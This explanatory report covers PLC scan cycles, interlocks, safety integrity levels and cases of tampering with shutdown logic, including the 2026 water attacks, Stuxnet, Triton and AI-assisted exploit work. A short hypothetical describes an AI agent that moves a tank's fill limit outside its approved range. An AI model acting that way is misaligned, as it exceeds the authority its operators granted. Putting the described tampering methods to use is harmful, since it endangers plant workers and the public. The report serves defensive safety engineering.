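# Safety interlocks and independent monitoring against unauthorised changes to industrial control logic

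## How industrial controllers, interlocks and alarms work

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a stored program and sets outputs such as pumps and valves. PLCs run waterworks, refineries, power stations and assembly lines. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives their typical life as 10 to 15 years, sometimes more. Operators watch the process and give commands on an operator display (HMI), while engineers write the program on an engineering workstation and load it onto the PLC from there.

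The program that runs a pump often also holds the rules that stop the pump when something goes wrong, so anyone who can change the program can change those rules. Attackers did this at US sites in 2026, disabling shutdown and alarm logic, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI and six other US agencies. Protecting a plant therefore means controlling changes to the program and keeping some protection outside it.

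### The scan cycle

A PLC runs its program in an endless loop, and engineers call each pass a scan. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) divides the scan into four steps. The controller first copies all its inputs into memory, where they stay fixed for the rest of the scan. It then runs the program from top to bottom using those values and stores the results in a second area of memory. Next, it copies the results to the output hardware, which can start or stop a pump, for example. Finally, it handles network messages, runs diagnostics and resets the watchdog, a timer that acts if a scan fails to finish on time. A scan typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds.

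Some controllers use a different order. The controller described in Siemens's manual *Cycle and response times* (2018) writes the outputs first, then reads the inputs, then runs the program. The difference hardly matters for a slow process like filling a tank.

The order of statements inside the program can matter much more, because each line uses the values that the lines above it have just set. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, give the example of a shift register, a row of memory bits in which every bit should move along one place at each pulse. The language model GPT-4o wrote one that overwrote the first bit and then copied the new value down the line, so a single pulse filled all four places with it. A correct version updates the last bit first and works backwards. The faulty program compiled and ran, and by the end of the test its outputs matched the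 correct ones again because a reset had removed the difference.

The watchdog detects a program that hangs, but it does not detect errors of this kind. An altered program that still finishes each scan on time resets the timer, as the original did.

### Languages and reusable blocks

The current edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for PLC languages (IEC, 2025) covers one textual language, structured text, and two graphical ones, ladder diagram and function block diagram. A further notation, the sequential function chart, organises a program into steps.

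Ladder logic imitates the drawings of the relay panels that PLCs replaced. According to Dantas and colleagues, over 60% of installed PLCs in North American and Japanese manufacturing use it. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), a paper on checking such programs mathematically, describes a ladder program as a set of rungs between two vertical power rails. A contact on a rung passes power when its variable is true, or when it is false if the contact is negated. A coil at the right-hand end writes the result to another variable. Contacts in series mean "and", and parallel branches mean "or". A rung with a "fill wanted" contact, a negated "tripped" contact and a "pump" coil therefore runs the pump if somebody wants water and nothing has tripped. Timers and counters appear on rungs as boxes and keep their values from one scan to the next, so what a rung does now can depend on what happened an hour ago.

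Structured text looks like ordinary programming code, similar to the teaching language Pascal, and suits calculations better. When engineers ask language models for control code, the models mostly write structured text. Chen and colleagues tested eight models on it.

Both languages let an engineer wrap a piece of logic into a reusable block, generally called a function block. The manufacturer Rockwell calls its version an Add-On Instruction. Rockwell Automation's *Add-On Instructions* explains that an engineer can define such a block once and use it across projects, or take one from somebody else. This saves work, but it can also hide changes. The main program shows the block only as a named box, so an edit inside it can change how a pump behaves while every rung around it looks the same. Rockwell also lets a block's author bar other users from seeing its internal logic. That prevents careless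 edits, but it also prevents a reviewer without the necessary rights from reading the block. The software can generate a signature for a block, which a reviewer can use for comparison.

### Project files and downloads

The project file holds a controller's program, settings and input/output configuration. The input/output configuration specifies which terminal carries the level signal and which one drives the pump, so a wrong entry can stop correct logic from working.

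A download transfers a program from the engineering software into the controller, while an upload copies a program out of the controller. After a download, the controller runs its own copy, which may later differ from the file on the workstation. Careful plants therefore keep a third copy, called the baseline, which is an approved version of the program and its settings, stored where neither the controller nor the workstation can alter it.

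### An illustrative tank

The worked examples from here on use one invented tank. It holds 100 cubic metres of water, so one cubic metre is one percent of the full level. With the outlet closed, the pump adds 1 cubic metre a minute. The PLC reads a level sensor and switches the pump through a contactor, a heavy relay that feeds power to the motor. A float switch near the top of the tank is wired directly to the contactor, separate from the PLC, so that it still works if the PLC does not.

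| Level | What happens | What acts | Minutes after 70%, pump running and outlet closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Normal end of a fill | PLC | 0 |
| 80% | Alarm | PLC, then the operator | 10 |
| 90% | Trip | PLC | 20 |
| 95% | Float switch cuts power to the pump | Wiring | 25 |
| 100% | Overflow | Nothing | 30 |

An alarm signals to an operator that a condition needs a response within a limited time. A trip is an automatic shutdown that brings equipment to a safe state when a limit is passed, which here means stopping the pump. At 80%, the operator of this tank has ten minutes before the trip and twenty before water reaches the floor. An interlock is a rule, in software or wiring, that blocks or stops an action while a dangerous condition holds, such as preventing the pump from starting while the tank is too full.

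*How history, principles and standards led to the safety PLC* (Batvaz, 2016) distinguishes alarms, which call for some decision or intervention, from trips, or shutdown systems, which need no response from an operator. Everyday usage is much less consistent. Batvaz lists "trip and alarm system", "emergency shutdown system" and "safety interlock system" as names for the same equipment, so anyone reading a plant's documents should check what a device does before trusting its label.

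The tank's program fits in a few lines of pseudocode. The notes in brackets are for the reader.

```
every scan:
    level = level sensor reading, in percent

    if level <= 40:  filling = on
    if level >= 70:  filling = off                        (normal control)

    alarm = (level >= 80)                                 (alarm)

    if level >= 90:  tripped = on                         (trip)
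    if reset pressed and level < 80:  tripped = off

    pump = (filling or manual) and not tripped            (interlock)
```

In a normal fill, customers have drawn the tank down to 40% and the outlet is now closed. The next scan turns `filling` on, and because nothing has tripped, the pump starts. While the level climbs from 40% to 70%, neither of the first two tests applies, so `filling` stays on. At 100 milliseconds a scan, the PLC runs the same lines about 18,000 times over the next half hour, with the same result each time. When the level reaches 70%, `filling` turns off and the pump stops, without any alarm having sounded.

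In an example of a normal trip, an operator switches the pump to manual at 60% to top up the tank, then leaves the control room to take a phone call. The program turns `filling` off at 70% as usual, but the pump keeps running because `manual` is still on. At 80% the alarm sounds, but nobody is there to hear it. Ten minutes later the level reaches 90%, `tripped` turns on, and the last line of the program stops the pump in the same scan, before the float switch has to act.

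The trip then stays on until the level has fallen below 80% and the operator presses reset. If the program only compared the level with 90%, the pump would restart as soon as somebody drew off a little water, and would keep switching on and off around the limit. The operator also has to take the pump out of manual before pressing reset, or it will start again immediately. A real program should prevent that restart.

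Statement order affects the result here too. If the `pump` line came above the trip lines, the pump would stop one scan late and deliver about 1.7 litres more. That much extra water would go unnoticed in a tank, but a one-scan delay could matter on a fast machine press.

### Basic control and safety systems

All of that pseudocode, including the trip, belongs to the basic control system, which consists of the controllers that run the process in normal operation. A safety instrumented system is separate equipment that only carries out trips. It has its own sensors, its own controller (called the safety controller or logic solver) and its own final devices, which are the valves or contactors that physically act on the process.

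These terms come from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems, whose first edition India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2003). The standard requires the basic control system to be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. A plant may count ordinary controls as a layer of protection, but only as reducing risk by a factor of less than ten unless it designs them to the safety standard, partly because a fault in those controls may itself start the dangerous event. A safety system need not contain software, so a float switch and a contactor could qualify if the plant designs, documents and tests them as the standard requires.

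In practice, safety and control systems are less separate than classic diagrams show. NIST notes that safety systems historically had no connection to the rest of the control system, but some modern designs let the two communicate or combine them in one device from one vendor.

A safety controller differs from an ordinary PLC mainly in how thoroughly it tests itself for faults. Batvaz describes internal test signals that run between scans and put the controller into a safe condition when they detect a failure. *Reliable Safety PLC Software* (Goble, 2003) adds checks that the essential parts of the program have run in the right order. Opinions differ on how much an ordinary PLC loses by lacking these tests. Batvaz warns of dangerous failures that stay hidden. The engineer William Mostia, in a reply printed under the same article, considers general-purpose PLCs very reliable and good enough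 for many simple safety functions. He estimates that the safety PLC accounts for less than about 10% of a safety system's failures, and sensors, valves and other field devices for the rest. But he also attributes around 80% of potential systematic errors, which people build into the system, to the PLC.

### Failure on demand, integrity levels and proof tests

A protective function rarely has to act, so its quality depends on whether it works when needed. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 fails, on average, one in every hundred times it is needed, and so cuts the risk by a factor of 100. Engineers specify safety functions using four safety integrity levels (SIL), which the standard defines as bands of average PFD over time.

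| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

SIL 1 is the most common level, according to Batvaz, and process plants rarely go above SIL 3. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, designers should avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because that performance is so hard to maintain over a plant's life. The level applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to contactor, so even an excellent controller cannot make up for a float that has rusted in place.

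A float switch can rust in place without anyone noticing, because it hangs dry above the water for years and looks the same stuck or free until the level reaches 95%. A proof test is a periodic test that reveals hidden failures like this one. A technician lifts the float and checks that the pump loses power. Testing often requires a bypass, which is a deliberate and normally temporary disabling of an interlock, trip or alarm. Designers have to specify how each bypass will be cleared, because a forgotten one leaves the plant as exposed as a broken switch would.

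PFD figures account only for random hardware failures, which occur at rates that engineers can estimate. The standard treats systematic failures, such as mistakes in design or software, as impossible to quantify statistically. An altered program behaves like a systematic failure. If somebody deletes the 90% line from the tank's program, the trip will fail on every demand, whatever PFD the plant has documented. A proof test that raised real water to 90% would expose the deletion, though possibly months later.

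### What counts as an unauthorised change

NIST lists unauthorised changes to instructions, commands or alarm thresholds among the incidents a plant may face. The threat sources it lists include hostile governments, disgruntled employees, human error and failure to follow procedure. Because many of these sources are not malicious, this report defines an unauthorised change as any change to logic, settings or configuration that did not pass the plant's approval process, whoever or whatever made it.

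In most of the hard cases, whoever makes an unauthorised change has legitimate access but not approval. An intruder who raises the tank's trip from 90% to 100% has neither. An insider who deletes the 80% alarm because it keeps going off has a valid password. So does a contractor who comes to fix a communications fault and downloads last year's project file, which quietly restores an old trip limit. An AI agent, meaning a language model or other learned system that takes actions through tools, such as editing a program or changing a setpoint, can also have access without approval. Suppose the plant lets an agent adjust the fill levels within approved limits to save electricity, and the agent moves the normal stop from 70% to 88%, outside those limits. The change is unauthorised even though the login was valid and the aim was harmless, and the 80% alarm will now sound on every fill until the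 operators learn to ignore it.

Ordinary operation, such as starting the pump or switching it to manual where procedure allows, falls outside the definition because it does not change the program or its settings. A bypass approved for one afternoon becomes unauthorised if it is left in place after that. A bad change that was approved is not unauthorised. It can cause the same flood, but the review failed in that case, and tighter control over who can reach the PLC would not have prevented it.

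## How shutdown logic has been altered

Intruders have disabled shutdown logic at working US plants. The fullest public account is joint advisory AA26-097A. In April 2026 the FBI and five other US agencies reported that Iranian-affiliated attackers had copied project files from PLCs and put false data on operator displays. On 22 July the agencies added that the attackers had also changed and deleted program logic, including logic inside Rockwell's Add-On Instructions. These changes disabled "critical shutdown and alarm logic", so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without operators being warned.

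The attackers rented servers, ran the manufacturers' own programming software on them, and connected to poorly secured PLCs that were reachable from the internet. They needed no new flaw in the products to get in. Such sessions are hard to distinguish from legitimate work because a plant's engineers use the same software for the same tasks. In April the agencies named only Rockwell controllers as confirmed targets, but by July they had seen the attackers target Schneider Electric and Siemens models too.

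Copying a project file does no harm by itself, but it shows an intruder how the control logic works. The tank's file would reveal the 90% limit, the terminal that drives the pump and the names engineers gave to both. The intruder keeps that knowledge even if the PLC is later disconnected. An owner who finds that someone copied the file therefore has reason to check the running program as well.

At one US victim, the FBI saw the attackers download an altered project file. They had kept the logic that downstream equipment depended on, but added logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe operating limits. On the tank, the equivalent would be an extra line that keeps `tripped` off. The pump would still start at 40% and stop at 70%, and the operators could watch hundreds of normal fills without noticing the change, because a normal fill never reaches 90%. They would find out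 when somebody left the pump in manual and it didn't stop at 90%.

The agencies do not name this victim or describe the equipment that the limits protected. They also do not say how many plants lost shutdown logic or whether any separate protection had to act. They mention operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed somewhat different damage when it announced the April findings: wiped configurations, tampering with sensors through software, and disrupted displays. The evidence that attackers disabled trips is good because it comes from investigators who worked with the victims, but outsiders cannot judge from it how close any plant came to an accident.

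### The water attacks of July 2026

A larger and much more visible wave of attacks began within days of the July update. Most of the damage reported from this second wave came from attackers locking owners out of their controllers, not from altered trips.

Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice dated 30 July. The attackers accessed two older Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, and changed their network addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment and in some cases could not control it. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

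If an attacker changed only the address of the tank's PLC, the operator display would lose its readings, but the trip logic would remain and the controller would go on filling and tripping as before. If the level sensor were at another site and sent its reading over the network, however, the pump's controller would have no level reading to act on. The FBI and EPA found that the effects varied with whether the PLC monitored or controlled equipment, and with how easily staff could switch to manual operation.

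NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that an operator in Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, found the treatment plant's pump stopped. Residents drew on a storage tank for the couple of hours it took workers to restore the flow by hand. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water advisory after a pump station failed in the night.

Estimates of the scale grew over the following weeks. Turan (2026), in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, reported more than 30 affected systems in Minnesota alone. Sources quoted in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* described attacks in a dozen states. By late August, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had counted more than 100 systems targeted during July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over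 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. These figures do not all measure the same thing, because a targeted system was not necessarily damaged.

The July wave overlaps with the earlier campaign in one respect, because at least one organisation noticed discrepancies in its ladder logic across several sites and reported modified project files. The FBI and EPA do not say whether the modified parts included trips or alarms. They warn that contractors often give many customers the same network set-up, so an attacker who gets into one site may be able to repeat the attack at the others.

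Iran is the leading suspect in the July wave, but the case is weaker than for the campaign in AA26-097A, which the agencies attribute outright to an Iranian-affiliated group. In their notice, the FBI and EPA do not name an attacker. Turan reported that investigators had reached no definitive conclusion and were considering whether the attackers had disguised themselves. Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026) reports that a memo to water utilities relayed a Minnesota warning that the activity matched the campaign CISA had described in April. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in November that Iranian government actors and pro-Iran criminals had targeted US water and energy networks since February. His statement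 was about the year in general and does not settle who was behind the July wave.

For someone protecting a plant, how an attack was carried out matters more than who carried it out, because if one group can reach a PLC from the internet, so can any other.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that a Belarusian antivirus company discovered in 2010, altered the process at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while operators saw normal readings. Gas centrifuges spin very fast and break easily, so the plant had a protection system, run by Siemens controllers, that isolated failing machines and relieved excess pressure.

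Ralph Langner, a control-system security consultant, reconstructed the Stuxnet attack in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). One version of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them back in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure build. The plant's protection program kept running, but it was receiving the recorded readings. A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges instead.

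For the tank, this would mean a level reading that varied plausibly between 60% and 65% while the water rose past 90%. The line `if level >= 90` would still be in the program, unchanged, but it would not trigger the trip because the reading would never reach 90%.

Stuxnet also hid its changes. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec, reports that an engineer who opened the controller's program on an infected workstation saw the original blocks instead of the altered ones. Checking a program on a compromised workstation can therefore fail to reveal tampering.

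Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated in 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

### Triton

Stuxnet deceived a protection system. In 2017, Triton entered the memory of Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

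The security company FireEye published the first detailed account that December. The attackers had gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety system. From there they installed software that could read and change the controllers' memory while the controllers kept running. Each controller had a physical key switch on its front panel that should have blocked new programs, but staff had left the switches in the programming position.

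The plant tripped because the attackers made a mistake. Triconex controllers run the same program on redundant processors and compare the results. While the attackers were working on the system, the program code on those processors failed a validation check. The controllers treated this as a fault and shut the process down.

The plant shut down twice before anyone found the intruders. The people who examined the equipment after the first shutdown, in June 2017, blamed an ordinary failure. The second, in August, led to a wider investigation that found the malicious software. When a safety controller trips for no clear reason, the plant loses money and there is pressure to restart, but here the unexplained trip was the best available evidence of an intrusion.

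The Triton attackers obtained the means to alter a plant's safety trips. Some descriptions say they switched off the safety system, which goes further than the public record supports. Investigators have not published any code that would have altered the trips, so the attackers' intended next step can only be inferred. In an indictment unsealed in 2022, US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian state research institute and alleged that the aim was to cause physical damage.

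This is still the most important case on record for plants with a safety instrumented system. The safety equipment was separate, but the attackers got in because a workstation that could program the safety controllers was reachable over the network. The self-tests worked, although they were designed to detect random hardware faults, and a more careful intruder might not have triggered them.

### Unitronics

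The next campaign, which was much cruder, began in November 2023. A group calling itself CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 PLCs with attached operator displays, all made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The FBI and its partners link the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the display at a water pressure station showed an anti-Israel slogan, and the staff switched to manual operation.

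The slogans on the screens got most of the attention, but the July 2026 update of AA26-097A records that the attackers also replaced the valid ladder logic on these devices with their own. Clearing a slogan from the screen does not remove this malicious code, and the update reports that investigators were still finding it more than two years later.

Replacing a whole program is easy to notice because the pump stops doing its job. The newer method keeps the useful logic but overrides the safe limits, which makes it much harder to notice. The same group may have moved from the first method to the second. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which traced 18 months of preparation by CyberAv3ngers. The group moved from slogans to copying project files,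 rewriting control logic and faking the values that operators see. Its targets included US water utilities and the British energy sector, and every controller it reached was open to the internet.

### AI-assisted attacks

Attackers have begun to use AI to write their tools. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by NSA, CISA and partner agencies, warns of AI-generated scripts that pass for ordinary monitoring software while reading and writing a controller's memory. The agencies published the warning on 19 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), and did not name the attackers.

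The agencies observed reconnaissance and practice. The attackers looked for exposed controllers, refined their scripts against particular models, and read and wrote data blocks, the areas of a Siemens PLC's memory where a program keeps values such as limits. The agencies think this was probably preparation for later disruption. Their warning lists tampering with interlocks and emergency shutdown systems as a possible consequence, not as something they had observed.

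The targeted models include the F-series versions of the S7-1500, which are safety controllers. An F-series controller can run ordinary control and safety functions in one device, so a plant that uses it for both has less separation between them.

NSA, CISA and partner agencies say, without giving measurements, that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such tools. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine he agreed that it is getting easier, but he thought the lesson for plants was still to stop giving attackers a path to the controller. That seems right for the attacks of 2026, nearly all of which began with a PLC that anyone could reach.

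The security company Forescout tested whether AI could adapt an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) from one controller to another. An exploit for one controller usually fails on another. Forescout already had one that worked on a PLC made by the German company WAGO, and it asked Anthropic's Claude models to adapt it to a similar WAGO PLC. It gave them the second controller's firmware (the built-in software that runs the control program) and a real device to test on.

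The models produced a working exploit, but they needed a lot of human help. They followed false leads, and one session produced an unusable exploit. A researcher had to steer them away from dead ends and supply missing analysis. The final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model use. After the main obstacle was removed, Claude went from a harmless test to two working demonstrations in 12 minutes, both of which only made the PLC send network messages. Forescout then tried to make the exploit more capable, and one attempt destroyed the PLC by overwriting part of its permanent memory.

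Forescout accepts that the same researcher could have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. But it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and it names Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as more advanced systems that are already finding flaws at scale. The amount of human help these models needed is better read as an upper limit, since stronger models may need less.

The experiment did not involve a safety trip, but Forescout had earlier used an exploit for the same flaw in a scenario where an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge. That attack required a great deal of expertise, and at the time Forescout advised most organisations not to treat such attacks as a high priority, but it now thinks they should reconsider.

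Finding new flaws already looks cheap. In a later Forescout study, an AI-based system searched ten pieces of network software used in industrial and other devices, and the team confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown. The models cost roughly $1,200 to $2,300 to run, according to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026). The search took about 10 hours and human validation about 80, compared with about nine months of manual analysis in a similar earlier project. The system rediscovered only 33 of 82 known flaws. Even so, plants that have put off dealing with an old controller because they assumed nobody would bother to attack it now have less reason to wait.

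### Bypasses that stay in place

Staff also disable protections, usually for a good reason. For example, a technician working on the tank's level sensor during a fill might force the level to 65% because the signal will jump about. The PLC then uses that figure whatever the sensor reads. If somebody calls her to another job, she may forget to remove the force.

Because 65% is below the normal stop level, `filling` stays on and the pump keeps running. The alarm and the trip both use the same false level, so neither activates. If the water was actually at 65% when she left, the float switch cuts the power 30 minutes later. If the float has rusted in place, the tank overflows five minutes after that while the display still reads 65%.

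One forgotten setting has removed the normal stop, the alarm and the trip together, and caused the event the trip was meant to prevent. An attack could hardly be more effective, and the controller would record only a valid user doing authorised work.

The deliberate bypass of an interlock contributed to two deaths at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, in August 2008. The plant used a pressure vessel to break down leftover methomyl, a pesticide, in hot solvent. The interlock was meant to keep methomyl out until operators had filled the vessel with clean solvent and heated it to a minimum safe temperature. If too much methomyl built up before then, it could react all at once. This happened on the night of the accident, and the vessel exploded.

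In its 2011 report, the US Chemical Safety Board found that staff had intentionally overridden the interlock, and treated this as a principal cause. They were restarting the unit after long maintenance, under pressure to resume production. The operators had not finished training on a new computer control system, and checks required before the restart were incomplete. The override was in place when the methomyl went in, so the interlock could not stop it.

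### Where somebody can alter a trip

These cases involve different parts of the control system, so a check on one part can miss a change in another. For example, comparing program text would reveal a deleted trip line but might not reveal a changed limit, because many programs store limits and timers as values outside the text.

Timers are easy to overlook. Engineers often delay a trip by a second or two so that a wave in the tank does not stop the pump. If somebody changed that delay to 20 minutes, the tank would overflow for 10 minutes before the trip acted, spilling 10 cubic metres of water onto the floor.

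Sensor scaling, the conversion of a raw signal into a percentage, can disable a trip while leaving the program intact. If the PLC reads only 0.8 of the true level, normal fills end with the tank actually at 87.5%. The alarm, still set at 80%, sounds as the water reaches the rim, and the trip would activate only at 112.5%. A wrong entry in the input/output mapping could be just as harmful, for instance by sending the stop command to a terminal with no pump connected.

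Operating mode determines whether the program runs and, on many controllers, whether the PLC will accept a download. If the program stops, the pump's behaviour depends on how its output is configured. Most designers would have the output switch off, but one set to hold its last state would keep the pump running after the program's trip logic had stopped. Everything else on the controller depends on the firmware, which, if altered, could ignore a correct program or report a false copy of it to the engineering software.

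In every row of the table except the forced-level case, an operator has left the pump in manual at 60%. In the forced-level case, the pump is filling automatically. None of these changes affects the float switch, so a working switch still stops the pump in every case.

| What somebody changes | Effect on the 90% trip | What the operator would see | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | A deleted or overridden trip line never stops the pump | Normal fills beforehand; the 80% alarm still sounds if its own line is intact | The running program differs from the baseline, perhaps only inside a reusable block |
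| Limits and timers | With the limit at 100% or a 20-minute delay, the trip comes too late | Normal fills and the 80% alarm; the new value, if the display shows settings | Stored values differ from the baseline, though the program text may match |
| Bypasses and forced values | A level forced to 65% disables the trip, the alarm and the normal stop | A steady 65% while the pump runs | The controller's list of forced values; the bypass log, if staff filled it in |
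| Sensor scaling and input/output mapping | With readings at 0.8 of the true level, the trip can never act | A plausible level that rises 0.8% a minute instead of 1%, and no alarm before the rim | Configuration differs from the baseline; a dipstick disagrees with the display |
| Operating mode | No trip while the program is stopped; the pump stops or keeps running, depending on its settings | Frozen or missing values, or a communications fault | A mode change in the controller's log; the position of the switch |
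| Firmware | The trip line is present but may have no effect | Possibly nothing unusual | Perhaps a wrong version or checksum; a proof test with real water would fail |

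## Deciding which protections must work without the controller

The tank's hardwired float switch can stop the pump whatever anyone does to the PLC. A large plant cannot protect everything this way, because it may have hundreds of trips, some too complicated to build from switches and relays. A safeguard like the float switch is most needed where one person or program could otherwise remotely disable every protection against a hazard.

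### Reviewing the hazards

Many process plants already hold most of the information they need. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant section by section, asks what would happen if, say, the pressure rose too high or the flow reversed, and lists the safeguards against each outcome. These studies mostly assume that equipment fails at random and people make honest mistakes. To cover tampering as well, the owner can go back over the results in four steps:

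1. List the serious hazards and what could cause each one.
2. List the safeguards against each hazard.
3. Mark every safeguard that one person or program could defeat remotely.
4. Where every safeguard has a mark, add one that nobody can defeat that way.

For the third step, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) generally treats control loops, safety instrumented functions and operators' responses to alarms as open to attack, and mechanical devices such as relief valves as safe from it. An operator's response is marked as open to attack because, as de Salis (2021) points out in *CYBER and IEC61511*, it depends on alarms and displays that an attacker may have falsified.

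In *Security PHA Review*, the safety consultant Edward Marszal applies this kind of review to an oil pipeline's pumping station. An attacker who controlled the station could override its high-pressure shutdown and alarms, then close a downstream valve and let the pump burst the pipe. Every safeguard in the original design relied on a microprocessor. Marszal suggests piping that can withstand the highest pressure the pump can produce, a relief line back to the inlet, or a relay that cuts the motor's power when its current is abnormal. He also suggests an analog copy of the existing shutdown, in which a pressure transmitter operates a relay and a valve without software.

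On the tank, the review finds one hazard that the float switch covers and one that it does not.

| Hazard | Safeguard | Could somebody defeat it remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | Normal stop at 70% | Yes |
| Overflow | Alarm at 80% and the operator's response | Yes |
| Overflow | Trip at 90% | Yes |
| Overflow | Float switch at 95% | No |
| Tank runs empty | Normal start at 40% | Yes |
| Tank runs empty | Operator notices a low level on the display | Yes |

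The float switch can only turn the pump off, so it would not help if an attacker kept the pump off and left customers without water. The owner could add a second float near the bottom of the tank that rings a bell directly, and a hand switch at the contactor that starts the pump without the PLC. The hand switch should leave the upper float in the circuit, or running the pump by hand could overflow the tank.

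Somebody should also trace the wiring before writing "no" in the last column. If the upper float's wires ran to a PLC input and the program controlled whether the pump stopped, the switch would look the same from the top of the tank, but an altered program could ignore it.

ISA and Kenexis, Marszal's consultancy, drop a scenario from the review if an attacker could not bring about its cause. Kenexis gives the example of an operator who adds two bags of an ingredient instead of three. This seems too lenient after the attacks of 2026. Once intruders had overridden the safe limits at a US victim, an ordinary mistake could have caused damage months later. It is safer to keep every scenario in which all the safeguards are marked, and to deal first with those an attacker could also start.

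De Salis reports that safety regulators increasingly consider HAZOP the wrong tool for assessing cyberattacks, whereas Marszal bases his method on it. A HAZOP is still a good inventory of causes and safeguards, but it can miss attacks that combine several unlikely actions, such as opening two valves that the study team never imagined open together. Reviewers should therefore ask about deliberate combinations too. They should also restrict access to the finished study, because it describes in detail how to cause an accident at the plant.

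When no physical safeguard is practical, Kenexis recommends stronger security for the equipment. It uses the four security levels in IEC 62443, the standard for protecting industrial control systems from attack. A scenario that could cause a minor injury might need level 2, and one that could kill several people might need level 3 or 4.

### Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six people massive overdoses, and some of them died. Its manufacturer, AECL, had replaced hardware interlocks with software, and the software had flaws that did not come from tampering.

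AECL had reused much of the program from an older machine, the Therac-20. According to Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, the same flaws had not been dangerous on the Therac-20 because it had independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. Leveson explains that AECL relied more on software for these functions on the Therac-25.

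AECL was slow to suspect the Therac-25's software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the company's first safety analysis left software out. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the design and claimed the machine was now 100,000 times safer. More overdoses followed, and operators could not tell what was happening because the intense beam overwhelmed the machine's radiation detectors, which then indicated a low dose.

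In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective. AECL was already planning a hardware circuit that would stop the beam after a single dangerous pulse. The FDA also required a hardware interlock on the turntable, the part that moves the right equipment into the beam's path. Its staff had concluded that they could not find every way the software might fail.

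Leveson and Turner advise keeping standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Thirty years later, Leveson found that designers in many industries were still replacing these interlocks with software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained. The advice also applies to tampering, because a circuit that responds directly to radiation, or to water at 95%, works regardless of why the program went wrong.

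Good interlocks can also hide faults, as the Therac-20's probably did until AECL reused its program. If the tank's float switch stops the pump, the normal stop and the 90% trip have both failed. The owner should investigate before anyone restarts the pump.

### Choosing the type of safeguard

When the review calls for a new safeguard, the owner usually has four types to choose from.

| Safeguard | Cost | Flexibility | Diagnostics | Exposure to remote tampering |
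|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve or overflow pipe | Often low, but high if the plant must treat what comes out | Very little; the spring or the pipe's height sets the limit | None; somebody has to inspect it | None |
| Hardwired switch and relay | Low for one function, but rises with each extra one | Changes need new parts or wiring | Usually none; faults stay hidden until a test | None, if no networked device is in the circuit |
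| Separate safety controller | High; it needs its own sensors, software and trained staff | High, though every change needs safety approval | Continuous self-tests | Through its workstation and any data link |
| Safety controller integrated with basic control | Lower, because the two share networks, tools or spare parts | High, with easy exchange of data | Continuous self-tests, with results in the same tools as basic control | Greater, because one intrusion may reach both systems |

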